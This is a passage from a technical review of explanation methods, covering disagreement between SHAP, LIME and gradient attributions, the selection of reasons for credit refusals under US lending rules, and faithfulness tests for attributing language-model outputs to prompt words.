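Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendants' data and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. In a third of the reasons they gave, participants cited a method's theory or how recent it was. In another third they said that an explanation matched their intuition, and in nearly a quarter that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

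Intuition is a poor way to judge explanations of a biased model. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to "sensitive features (age, race)" and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who expects a model to rely on prior convictions could as easily have dismissed the same explanation as a fault of the method.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore describes only 12 people, though it is still worrying because they explain models professionally.

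### Two methods on one credit model

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, August 2026) shows the problem on a larger set of loans. Pratama and Tseng trained a combination of five models on 32,581 loan applications, then ranked its 17 input columns by average importance under SHAP and under LIME. The two top-ten lists shared eight columns, compared with about six for random lists. Of the 28 pairs that those eight columns form, 20 were in the same order in both lists (Kendall's τ = 0.43).

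That correlation leaves out the largest disagreement. LIME ranked outright home ownership first, but SHAP ranked it eleventh, so it was not among the shared columns. The top-three lists had only one column in common, which matters because a notice to a borrower has room for only a few reasons. However, these rankings are averages over 100 applications for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so some of the difference may come from the samples. The averages also do not show how often the leading reason would change for an individual applicant.

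Pratama and Tseng also worry about the signs of the attributions. Income had its more common sign in only 53% of the applications they explained with SHAP, which they compare to a coin flip. But the signs need not be unreliable. SHAP measures each applicant against an average, so a high income should usually lower the predicted risk and a low income should raise it. If about half of the applicants earn more than is typical, we would expect a roughly even split.

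Errors can also enter after the attribution. The system passed its top-scored columns to a small language model, which wrote the explanation. In one case, an applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000, and the credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. The language model wrote that the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a business had raised the risk, but according to the attributions, all three had lowered it. The explanation also left out the size of the loan, which had by far the largest attribution. A single case cannot show how common such errors are, but a program could have caught this one by checking the column names and the directions of their effects in the text against the scores.

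### What the law requires of the reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, entitles people who are refused credit to the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The lender states them in an adverse action notice. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method for selecting the reasons.

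Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. They say that requiring lenders to state their reasons is meant to make discrimination less likely and to help applicants improve their position or correct errors in their records. A plausible but false reason would defeat both purposes.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of Regulation B, issued guidance that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the duty remains because the statute and the official interpretation did not change.

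The second change is a rule the CFPB published in April 2026, which removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending policy could break the law because of its unequal results for a protected group, even if the lender did not intend them. The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that opposes the change. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the courts may not accept the agency's reading of the statute. The new rule keeps the notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such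 as race or sex.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve:

1. Choose the reference applicant and group closely related columns into factors.
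2. Compute the log-odds of default for both applicants, $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability of default.
3. Start from the reference and switch the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, recording how much each switch changes the log-odds.
4. Average each factor's change over every order of switching.
5. Give the factors with the largest averages as the reasons.

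The averages are Shapley values with the reference applicant as the baseline, so they add up to the gap in log-odds between the two applicants.

In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Whichever of the two is switched first adds 0 and the other then adds 4, so averaging over both orders gives each 2. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

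| Factor | Share under the procedure | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would give late payments and inquiries. Suppose the refused applicant's log-odds are 2.5, a 92% chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 25%, which is −1.1 in log-odds. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, correcting it would lower the log-odds to −1.5, or 18%, and the applicant would be approved. Removing only the late payments would leave the chance of default at 38%, and removing only the inquiries would leave it at 50%. The notice would direct the applicant to two entries that could not individually reverse the decision, and would omit utilisation, which could.

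The last column of the table shows the results of occlusion, with the reference applicant as the baseline. Occlusion would have served this applicant better, but it would miss a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad, as it did with $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open whether to use Shapley averaging. Averaging avoids counting a joint effect twice, which matters if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap. The regulation does not give the phrase that meaning, and the notice does not include shares. The aim of helping applicants find important errors is a reason not to average, but it does not determine which rule to use instead.

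They find better support for using an approved applicant close to the cut-off as the reference. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one of the regulation's examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. A close reference also shows applicants where they fell short of approval, which a comparison with an excellent borrower may not. The procedure allows such a reference, but the illustration in Nair and colleagues uses the 75th percentile of every column. The model gave this profile a 1.6% chance of default, far below the 25% cut-off.

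### Two approved groups, two different reasons

Choosing a reference close to the cut-off still leaves many options. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), Agus Sudjianto (also one of the Wells Fargo researchers) and Burakov tried two ways of choosing, using simulated credit records whose true default formula they had written. They trained a model on the records, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and compared each refused applicant with 50 approved ones just inside the cut-off. In one version, they drew the 50 at random from everyone in that range. In the other, they took the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, measured by how often the model's decision trees sorted the two records into the same end point.

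In this simulation, switching the reference changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the random references but replacing the trained model with the true formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of reference affected the reasons much more than errors in the model did.

The table shows the applicant with the largest change. This person used 53% of their available credit and had one account more than 90 days late. Contributions are in log-odds.

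| | Random approved applicants | Most similar approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Their average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share of them with a late account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit (limit, balance and utilisation) | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of the age of the credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including smaller factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

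The random references used as much of their credit as the applicant did, so utilisation could not explain the gap. The similar references had all been late with payments too, which shifted much of the gap to revolving credit. Both groups meet the condition that Shanklin and colleagues defend, and both sets of contributions are correct for their own comparison, but the applicant would receive different advice depending on which group was used.

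Against the random references, the second reason would be the age of the credit file, although this applicant's oldest account was over 24 years old. The applicant would probably find this reason absurd, but it is faithful to the model. The true formula gives nearly the same contribution (+0.46), because Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately made a young file lower the risk for people who use much of their credit.

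### How a protected or spurious feature can go unnamed

The same choices can keep a feature out of the notice even though it affected the decision. This can happen when a contribution is split among several correlated columns. Suppose the postcode, the nearest branch and local house prices nearly always go together, and each adds 1 to the log-odds for everyone in one district. If late payments add 2 and inquiries add 1.5, a notice with two reasons will not mention where the applicant lives, even though location adds 3 in total.

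Grouping the three columns would put the district first, with a contribution of 3. Nair and colleagues recommend grouping, partly because switching correlated columns separately creates applicants unlike any in the data. For one of their refused applicants, who had serious arrears, the largest contributions before grouping were the number of accounts 30 days late (1.85), the amount past due (1.71) and credit age (1.57). After grouping, late payments contributed 4.48 and credit age came second with 1.79, so a notice listing two reasons would no longer give essentially the same reason twice. But somebody must decide which columns belong together, which is easy for two counts of late payments but harder for a postcode and a column that nobody has recognised as a stand-in for it.

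Methods that measure what each column adds to all the others do even worse with duplicate columns. Sudjianto and Burakov show that two columns that record the same late payment both score zero.

A feature can also rank low in an explanation because another feature summarises it. In Pratama and Tseng's loan data, a record of earlier defaults was among the strongest predictors in a simple linear model, but SHAP ranked it sixteenth of 17 columns in their combined model. They attribute this to the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects the applicant's credit history. A notice could give the loan grade as a reason and leave out the defaults behind it. They say such a notice may describe the model accurately but still mislead the reader about the decision.

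The same can happen with race or sex. If a model never receives an applicant's race but uses a postcode closely associated with it, an accurate notice will give the postcode as the reason. The applicant cannot tell from the notice that the model treats one group worse. Finding that out requires comparing outcomes across many applicants, which is the kind of evidence the effects test made relevant.

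If the refused applicant and the reference applicant have the same value for a feature, that feature contributes exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it, just as a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline. If the refused applicant and all the references come from the penalised district, the district will not appear among the reasons. Choosing references similar to the applicant makes this more likely, because they tend to share the features that the model uses. A lender looking for spurious features should therefore also compare applicants with references who differ in the suspected feature, even if it uses other references for its notices.

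These omissions can all happen by accident, but Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that someone can deliberately build a biased model whose explanations don't reveal the bias.

### When the models themselves differ

Two lenders might refuse the same person for different reasons because their models work differently, and both notices could then be accurate. It is a separate problem when two methods disagree about one model, and the credit study allows a rough comparison of the two problems. Pratama and Tseng used SHAP on each of the five models in their combination, and the rankings had an average τ of 0.78. On the combined model, the SHAP and LIME rankings had a τ of 0.43. The method seems to have mattered more than the model, although the two figures cover different sets of columns.

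In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026), Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb examine whether equally accurate models with different explanations behave differently. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and another 85 to predict the quality of red wine. They kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then compared pairs of these models on their top-ranked feature for the same input.

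With SHAP, the top features differed in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. With LIME, they differed in 3% and under 1%. When two models had different top features, Spieker and colleagues changed each feature by a fixed amount and checked whether each model responded more strongly to its own top feature than the other model did. For SHAP, this check failed in 76% of cases for houses and 66% for wine, about as often as for random attributions. The researchers conclude that such differences often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

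The check may not be a fair test of SHAP, because it measures how sensitive a model is to a small shift, whereas SHAP measures how much a feature's value contributed compared with an average input. The two can rank features differently even in a linear model such as $3x_1 + x_2$. The low rates of disagreement may also reflect how alike the models were, since all 16 house-price models were versions of gradient boosting. A lender can use the same check before telling two borrowers that two models judged them on different grounds, by changing the columns in question and seeing whether the models respond differently.

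If several models are equally accurate, a lender can also pick one whose reasons are easier to state. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks with a penalty whenever the plain gradient and integrated gradients disagreed. The penalty also made other methods agree more. On Californian housing data, SmoothGrad and LIME put pairs of features in the same order 79% of the time, up from 56%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The penalty probably works by making the network more nearly linear. A linear model can rely on a postcode as easily as any other model can, so agreement between explanations is not evidence that the model doesn't rely on spurious features.

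Nair and colleagues call selecting reasons straightforward when a model just adds up a separate effect for each column. Shapley values and occlusion agree on such a model, so the applicant with the misreported utilisation would see the full effect of the error. The lender would still have to choose which person to compare the applicant with.

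## Attributing a language model's answer to the words of its prompt

A credit model gives each applicant one number, so a lender has one output to attribute. A language model such as Llama or Mistral writes its answer one token at a time, and each token is a separate output. At every step, the model reads the prompt $x$ and the tokens it has already written, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $n$ tokens is the product

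$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor has its own list of attribution scores, one for each token of the prompt and of the answer so far. A 200-token prompt with a 100-token answer therefore produces 100 lists with 24,950 scores in total, too many to read in practice.

Researchers reduce this number in different ways. If the prompt asks for a single word, such as "Positive" or "Negative", they explain only that word. For longer answers, *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tests the attributions of every fifth token and averages the results. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole answer as one output. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains only the token at which an answer first goes wrong.

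The choice of which output words to explain affects whether a developer would find a spurious feature. Suppose an actor's name in a review leads the model to write "Negative", followed by a paragraph of reasons. The reasons depend mostly on the word "Negative", which is now part of the input, so their attributions may give the name almost no weight, and the developer would see the name's influence only in the attribution of "Negative" itself.

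Language models can also recall information that is missing from the prompt. One prompt used by Shilpika and colleagues contains a passage about NASA's launch of the Cassini probe in 1997, followed by a question about the launch date. A model that learned the date in training could answer "1997" even with the date deleted from the passage, and occlusion would then give the date a score of zero. This is the same redundancy as in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, but here the second source is in the model's parameters, so deleting words from the prompt cannot remove it. Replacing 1997 with a false year would be a better test of whether the model uses the passage.

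### A faithfulness score that favoured random attributions

Huang and Chan found a fault in the soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which damage words in proportion to their attributions instead of deleting the top ones. In the version that Zhao and Shan adapted to generated text in 2024, a word's attribution $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the chance that the word keeps its embedding. Otherwise, zeros replace the whole embedding. The test then measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

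$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_{\text{blank}} - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_{\text{blank}}}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_{\text{blank}}}.$$

$H_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance after mostly keeping the high-scored words, $H_{\text{remove}}$ is the distance after mostly removing them, and $H_{\text{blank}}$ is the distance after blanking every word. Higher is better for both scores, whereas lower is better for ordinary sufficiency.

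The table gives the results for Llama on film reviews. Value Zeroing is a perturbation method that blanks a token inside the model and measures how much the internal representations change. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.

| Attribution | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness | Average number of words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.132 | 0.005 | 80 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 0.013 | 62 |
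| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.005 | 18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.087 | 0.006 | 21 |
| Raw attention | 0.052 | 0.004 | 17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 0.004 | 8 |

Random scores beat integrated gradients on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089. Random scores are spread evenly, so the test keeps many words, while integrated gradients gives most words scores close to zero, so the test keeps few. A review with 80 of its words left resembles the original more than one with 18, almost regardless of which words remain.

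The correction fixes the expected share of words kept, $\pi$. It raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 would keep 29% of the words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 45%. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve as the final score.

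The formula leaves scores of zero unchanged, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If a method gives 40% of the words a score of exactly zero, it cannot keep more than 60% of the words unless someone first adds a small amount to the zero scores.

### No clear winner after the correction

Grad-ELLM combines attention weights with gradients. The score of token $i$ in one attention layer is

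$$H_i = \max\Bigl(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Bigr),$$

where $\lambda_i$ comes from the attention weight, $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the vector that the layer mixes in, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to entry $c$ of the layer's output. With ordinary attention weights, the earlier layer with two tokens would get scores of 0.08 and 0.40, which are the tokens' actual contributions. Grad-ELLM replaces the weights with a flatter version, so that a few large ones do not hide the rest, and can add up several layers. It also sets negative scores to zero, so it cannot show a name that pushed the model away from the answer it gave.

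Huang and Chan tested nine kinds of attribution on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Three datasets required one-word answers (two of film reviews and one of yes-or-no questions about a passage), and two required longer text (answers to questions about stories, and continuations of biographies). The table gives the corrected scores averaged over all five datasets. ReAGent is a perturbation method that replaces words with alternatives proposed by RoBERTa.

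| Attribution | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.365 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.779 |
| Raw attention | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.768 |
| Plain gradient | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.878 |
| Gradient times input | 0.467 | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.878 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.458 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.864 |
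| DeepLIFT | 0.460 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.887 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.463 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.766 |
| ReAGent | 0.419 | 0.459 | 0.502 | 0.761 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.454 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.919 |

On sufficiency, every method now beats random scores, but attention, the gradient methods and Value Zeroing score within 0.012 of each other on both models. ReAGent did worse, possibly because Huang and Chan limited its number of trials to save computing time. The advantage over random scores also depends on how much text remains. On short film-review sentences with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when at least half of the words were kept. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the model needs that much context for the task or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

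Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead is weak. On Llama, the lead is 0.003, and Grad-ELLM did not come first on any single dataset there. On Mistral, the average depends heavily on the yes-or-no questions because their scores ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while every score on the other four datasets was below 1. Without them, Value Zeroing (0.568) and raw attention (0.567) have the highest averages, and Grad-ELLM is fourth with 0.550.

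A score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than blanking all of them. Random scores reached 1.89 on those questions. The blank prompt may by chance have produced an answer close to the original, which would make $H_{\text{blank}}$ small and inflate every score. Random scores still beat the plain gradient on Llama and raw attention on Mistral, so using a fixed share of words did not fully correct comprehensiveness.

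Huang and Chan proposed both Grad-ELLM and the corrected test. For each model and dataset, they also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines by picking the one that did best on these same test scores. The other methods had no comparable tuning. Huang and Chan acknowledge that Grad-ELLM's evenly spread attribution scores suit soft tests better than tests that depend on the exact order of the top words.

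An order-based test gave a different result. Huang and Chan deleted the top-scored tokens of film reviews 5% at a time and recorded how often the predicted label flipped, with higher results being better. Raw attention, which did badly on LSTMs in 2019, was among the best methods here, with 0.313 on Llama and 0.335 on Mistral. Value Zeroing also did well (0.324 and 0.316), as expected of a method that itself blanks tokens. Grad-ELLM got 0.288 and 0.297, integrated gradients got 0.242 and 0.258, and randomly assigned token scores got 0.249 on both models.

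Blanking a word removes its content and also changes the attention weights of the remaining words, as in the two-token layer. To separate these effects, Huang and Chan ran a second version of their test that reuses the attention weights from the intact prompt, so only the content disappears. In one of the two models, Grad-ELLM then scored highest on comprehensiveness (0.664), followed by the plain gradient (0.644). When the attention weights could change, the plain gradient ranked last or near the middle. The methods may therefore disagree partly because they differ in which of the two effects they capture.

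None of these prompts contained a planted shortcut. In one negative review, Grad-ELLM highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to highlight only "positive". The phrase is the more plausible reason for a negative label, but a model that handles negation poorly might have responded to "positive" alone.

### How many highlighted words two methods share

Two explanations of one text can differ more than averages over datasets show. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*. DeBERTa-v3, a successor of BERT, classifies medical abstracts without generating text. It estimates the probability that an abstract implies each of several statements, such as "this describes a disorder of the digestive system", and the statement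 with the highest probability determines the category.

They took the 20 highest-scored tokens from SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient times input, and attention times its gradient. They compared each pair of lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The average was 0.27, or between eight and nine shared tokens out of 20. SHAP and LIME overlapped most on average (0.31), and SHAP and attention times its gradient overlapped least (0.19).

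Agreement was highest for an abstract about a tumour (0.33) and lowest for one in the category "general pathological conditions" (0.17), for which LIME and occlusion shared about one token. The model correctly classified only 6% of the abstracts in that category. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues suggest that disagreement could be a warning that a prediction is unreliable. This is plausible, but the model had correctly classified all five abstracts in the comparison. There was also only one abstract per category, so the averages cannot separate the effect of the category from that of the individual abstract.

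Their inspection of errors is more useful for finding shortcuts. The model assigned a study of outpatient lung biopsies to the cancer category, and SHAP gave by far the most weight to "biopsy". The word often appears in texts about cancer, so a developer has good reason to suspect that the model uses it as a shortcut. The developer could test whether the word itself drives the predictions by replacing "biopsy" with "tissue sampling" in many abstracts.

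### Scoring a word against the whole answer

Shilpika and colleagues avoid the unfamiliar inputs that come from deleting or blanking a word by averaging over the words that could have stood in its place. For prompt $p$, answer $r$ and the word at position $\mu$, the attribution is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(r \mid p_{\mu \to w})\; P(w \mid \text{rest of } p)}.$$

Here $p_{\mu \to w}$ is the prompt with word $w$ at position $\mu$. The second factor in the sum is the model's probability of $w$ at that position, given the words on both sides. A language model directly predicts only the next token, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to account for the words that follow.

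A word scores highly only if it changes the answer and is hard to guess from its surroundings. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.6 with the original word and 0.1 with any other. If the original word has a 10% chance given its surroundings, the answer's average probability is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15, and the score is log(0.6/0.15), or 1.39. If the original word has a 90% chance, the average is 0.55 and the score is only 0.09, even though the model relies on the word equally in both cases.

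This is a serious weakness for finding shortcuts, because many spurious features are predictable. The newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on the header word "Posting", but a language model could probably predict that word from the rest of the header, so the word would score close to zero. A low score can mean either that the model did not need the word or that it could predict the word from the rest of the prompt, and the developer cannot tell which.

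The method did reveal that a small Llama model's answer about when the Cassini probe was launched depended on an irrelevant label in the prompt. The label, "Passage", was split into two tokens, and the second received a negative score, which means that the model's rather confused answer would have been more likely with other tokens there. The preferred replacement was the ending of "Sentence". Shilpika and colleagues confirmed the label's effect by rerunning the model, which gave a more coherent answer when the label was changed to "Sentence" or even to the nonsense word "Passentence".

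Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with gradient times input, a gradient version of SHAP, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent. They used six models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters, seven prompts, and four existing scores: infidelity, normalised AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They report that their method was better than or close to the others in most cases. They show the results only as charts, and seven prompts are too few to establish small differences. They also tested deletions by replacing words instead of removing them, which resembles what their own method does.

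Their method has no settings to choose, but it requires computing the probability of the answer with every token in the vocabulary substituted at every position in the prompt. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt has 4.5 million variants. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most probable tokens, which would save time but add a setting.

### Why the model wrote one word instead of another

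A developer usually looks for an explanation because an answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between two logits,

$$\Delta \ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{better token}),$$

at the first point where the answer goes wrong. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. If a prompt asks for a poem without commas and the model writes a comma, the general topic of the poem makes little difference to the choice between a comma and "and", whereas the instruction should matter a lot.

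AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for models with attention layers, produced the attributions. It takes one backward pass through the model, which made it practical for records of AI agents at work that averaged 12,374 tokens. The other prompts, which tested instruction-following, mathematics and programming, averaged between 54 and 169 tokens.

Finding the two tokens to compare was harder than computing the attributions. Four language models each proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. Substituting the better token had to put the answer back on a correct course, and the model had to prefer the wrong token by a clear margin. Only about 196 of 926 failures passed these tests. The method therefore suits errors that come from one bad choice of token, and is of little use for explaining answers that go wrong gradually.

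Tan and colleagues then read the attribution maps by hand and judged that, for instruction-following, agent tasks and programming, the map alone revealed the cause in most cases. In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. For example, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma despite the instruction not to. The word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma in that model's attribution, though it did in the attribution for the version with 4 billion parameters.

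Other maps showed weight on an irrelevant token, which is closer to a shortcut. One programming task asked for the even digits between `a` and `b`, which might be given in either order. The correct code starts from the smaller of the two, but the small model's code started from `a`. AttnLRP gave much of the weight to "(a" in the function's first line, which suggests that the model was copying the order of the arguments. For a larger model, AttnLRP gave that token much less weight.

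Attribution left many mathematical errors unexplained. In one, the model had to give the next digit of $1.0175^{20} \approx 1.4$ and chose 0 instead of 1. The error arose in the model's internal calculation, so the prompt contains nothing misleading to attribute it to.

These judgements depend on whether a map makes sense to the person reading it, so they reflect plausibility more than faithfulness. Some independent support comes from an experiment in which masking about two of the top-scored tokens, on average, stopped the model from preferring the wrong token. However, the masked prompts are unfamiliar inputs, so it is important to compare this result with the effect of masking random tokens.

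Tan and colleagues also report that the attributions of larger models moved from supporting the wrong token towards opposing it, and take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. Part of this change follows from the method. Relevance propagation divides $\Delta \ell$ among the tokens, so when a larger model prefers the better token and $\Delta \ell$ becomes negative, the sum of the scores should become more negative. AttnLRP conserves this sum only approximately, but the scores would still move in the same general direction even if the larger model had learned a different shortcut. It is more informative that the instruction was one of the places where the attributions changed.

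### When the model changes but its accuracy does not

Companies often compress a language model before they deploy it, so the version a developer checked may differ from the one people use. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 of the 32 or 36 attention layers in each of five models, starting with the layers that changed their input least. They measured accuracy and the faithfulness scores of LIME and kernel SHAP on eight datasets.

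Accuracy often stayed about as high while the faithfulness scores changed a lot. The table gives the LIME results for Llama-3 on yes-or-no questions. It uses the ordinary versions of the scores, so lower sufficiency is better.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
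| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Tropeano and colleagues conclude that removing layers can make explanations less faithful in ways that accuracy does not show. The second row is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because removing one layer seemed to ruin the explanations but removing three more restored them. If the first layer removed had been essential to the explanations, the later rows should be just as bad.

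The scores may have changed without any change in how well LIME describes the model. Both scores are differences in the model's confidence, and Tropeano and colleagues note that removing layers tends to lower confidence. When confidence starts lower, it has less room to fall as words are removed. Each compressed version is a different model, so the rescaling that Edin and colleagues proposed would help to separate the effect of lower confidence from a change in how well LIME describes the model.

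The top-ranked words changed more gradually. Removing one layer from Mistral left LIME's top words almost unchanged on a set of school science questions, but the overlap with the original words shrank as more layers were removed. Agreement with the words human annotators had marked stayed fairly stable even when the faithfulness scores did not. A developer who found no shortcut in the original model should therefore repeat the check on the compressed one, even if its explanations look equally sensible.

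### Scoring features inside the model

Words may be the wrong units for explaining a language model. A single word can matter for several reasons, and errors such as a wrong digit do not come from any particular word. An alternative is to score what the model computes from the words. When the input map was unclear, Tan and colleagues did this by tracing how relevance flows between the hidden states, the vectors at each token in each layer.

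In one case, the prompt told the model to repeat a request and then answer it with names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model copied the next word of the prompt, "First", instead of opening a bracket. The input map showed strong scores for both options. The trace showed that support for the bracket rose from 6.7 to 14.0 at layer 16 and overtook support for "First". "First" then made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the model output it. A developer can use the trace to see where in the model the mistake happened, which the input map doesn't show.

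A hidden state mixes many kinds of information, so other researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite it as a combination of separate learned features, ideally with one meaning each. Tan and colleagues point out that this requires a new network for every model and has mostly worked on short prompts.

Attribution methods can still disagree when the features are perfectly separated. Suppose the model's output is $2z_1 + z_2$, where the learned features $z_1$ and $z_2$ represent harsh criticism and the presence of an actor's name. In one review their values are 1.2 and 4, and each averages 1 over all reviews. The gradient gives them scores of 2 and 1, which ranks criticism first. SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from its average, which gives 0.4 and 3 and ranks the name first. The ranking reverses for the same reason it did with the raw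 features in $3x_1 + x_2$.

A learned feature that clearly represents something, such as actors' names, gives the developer something specific to test. But the developer still has to find out which words in the prompt activated the feature. That requires a second attribution, from the feature back to the words, with its own choice of method and baseline.
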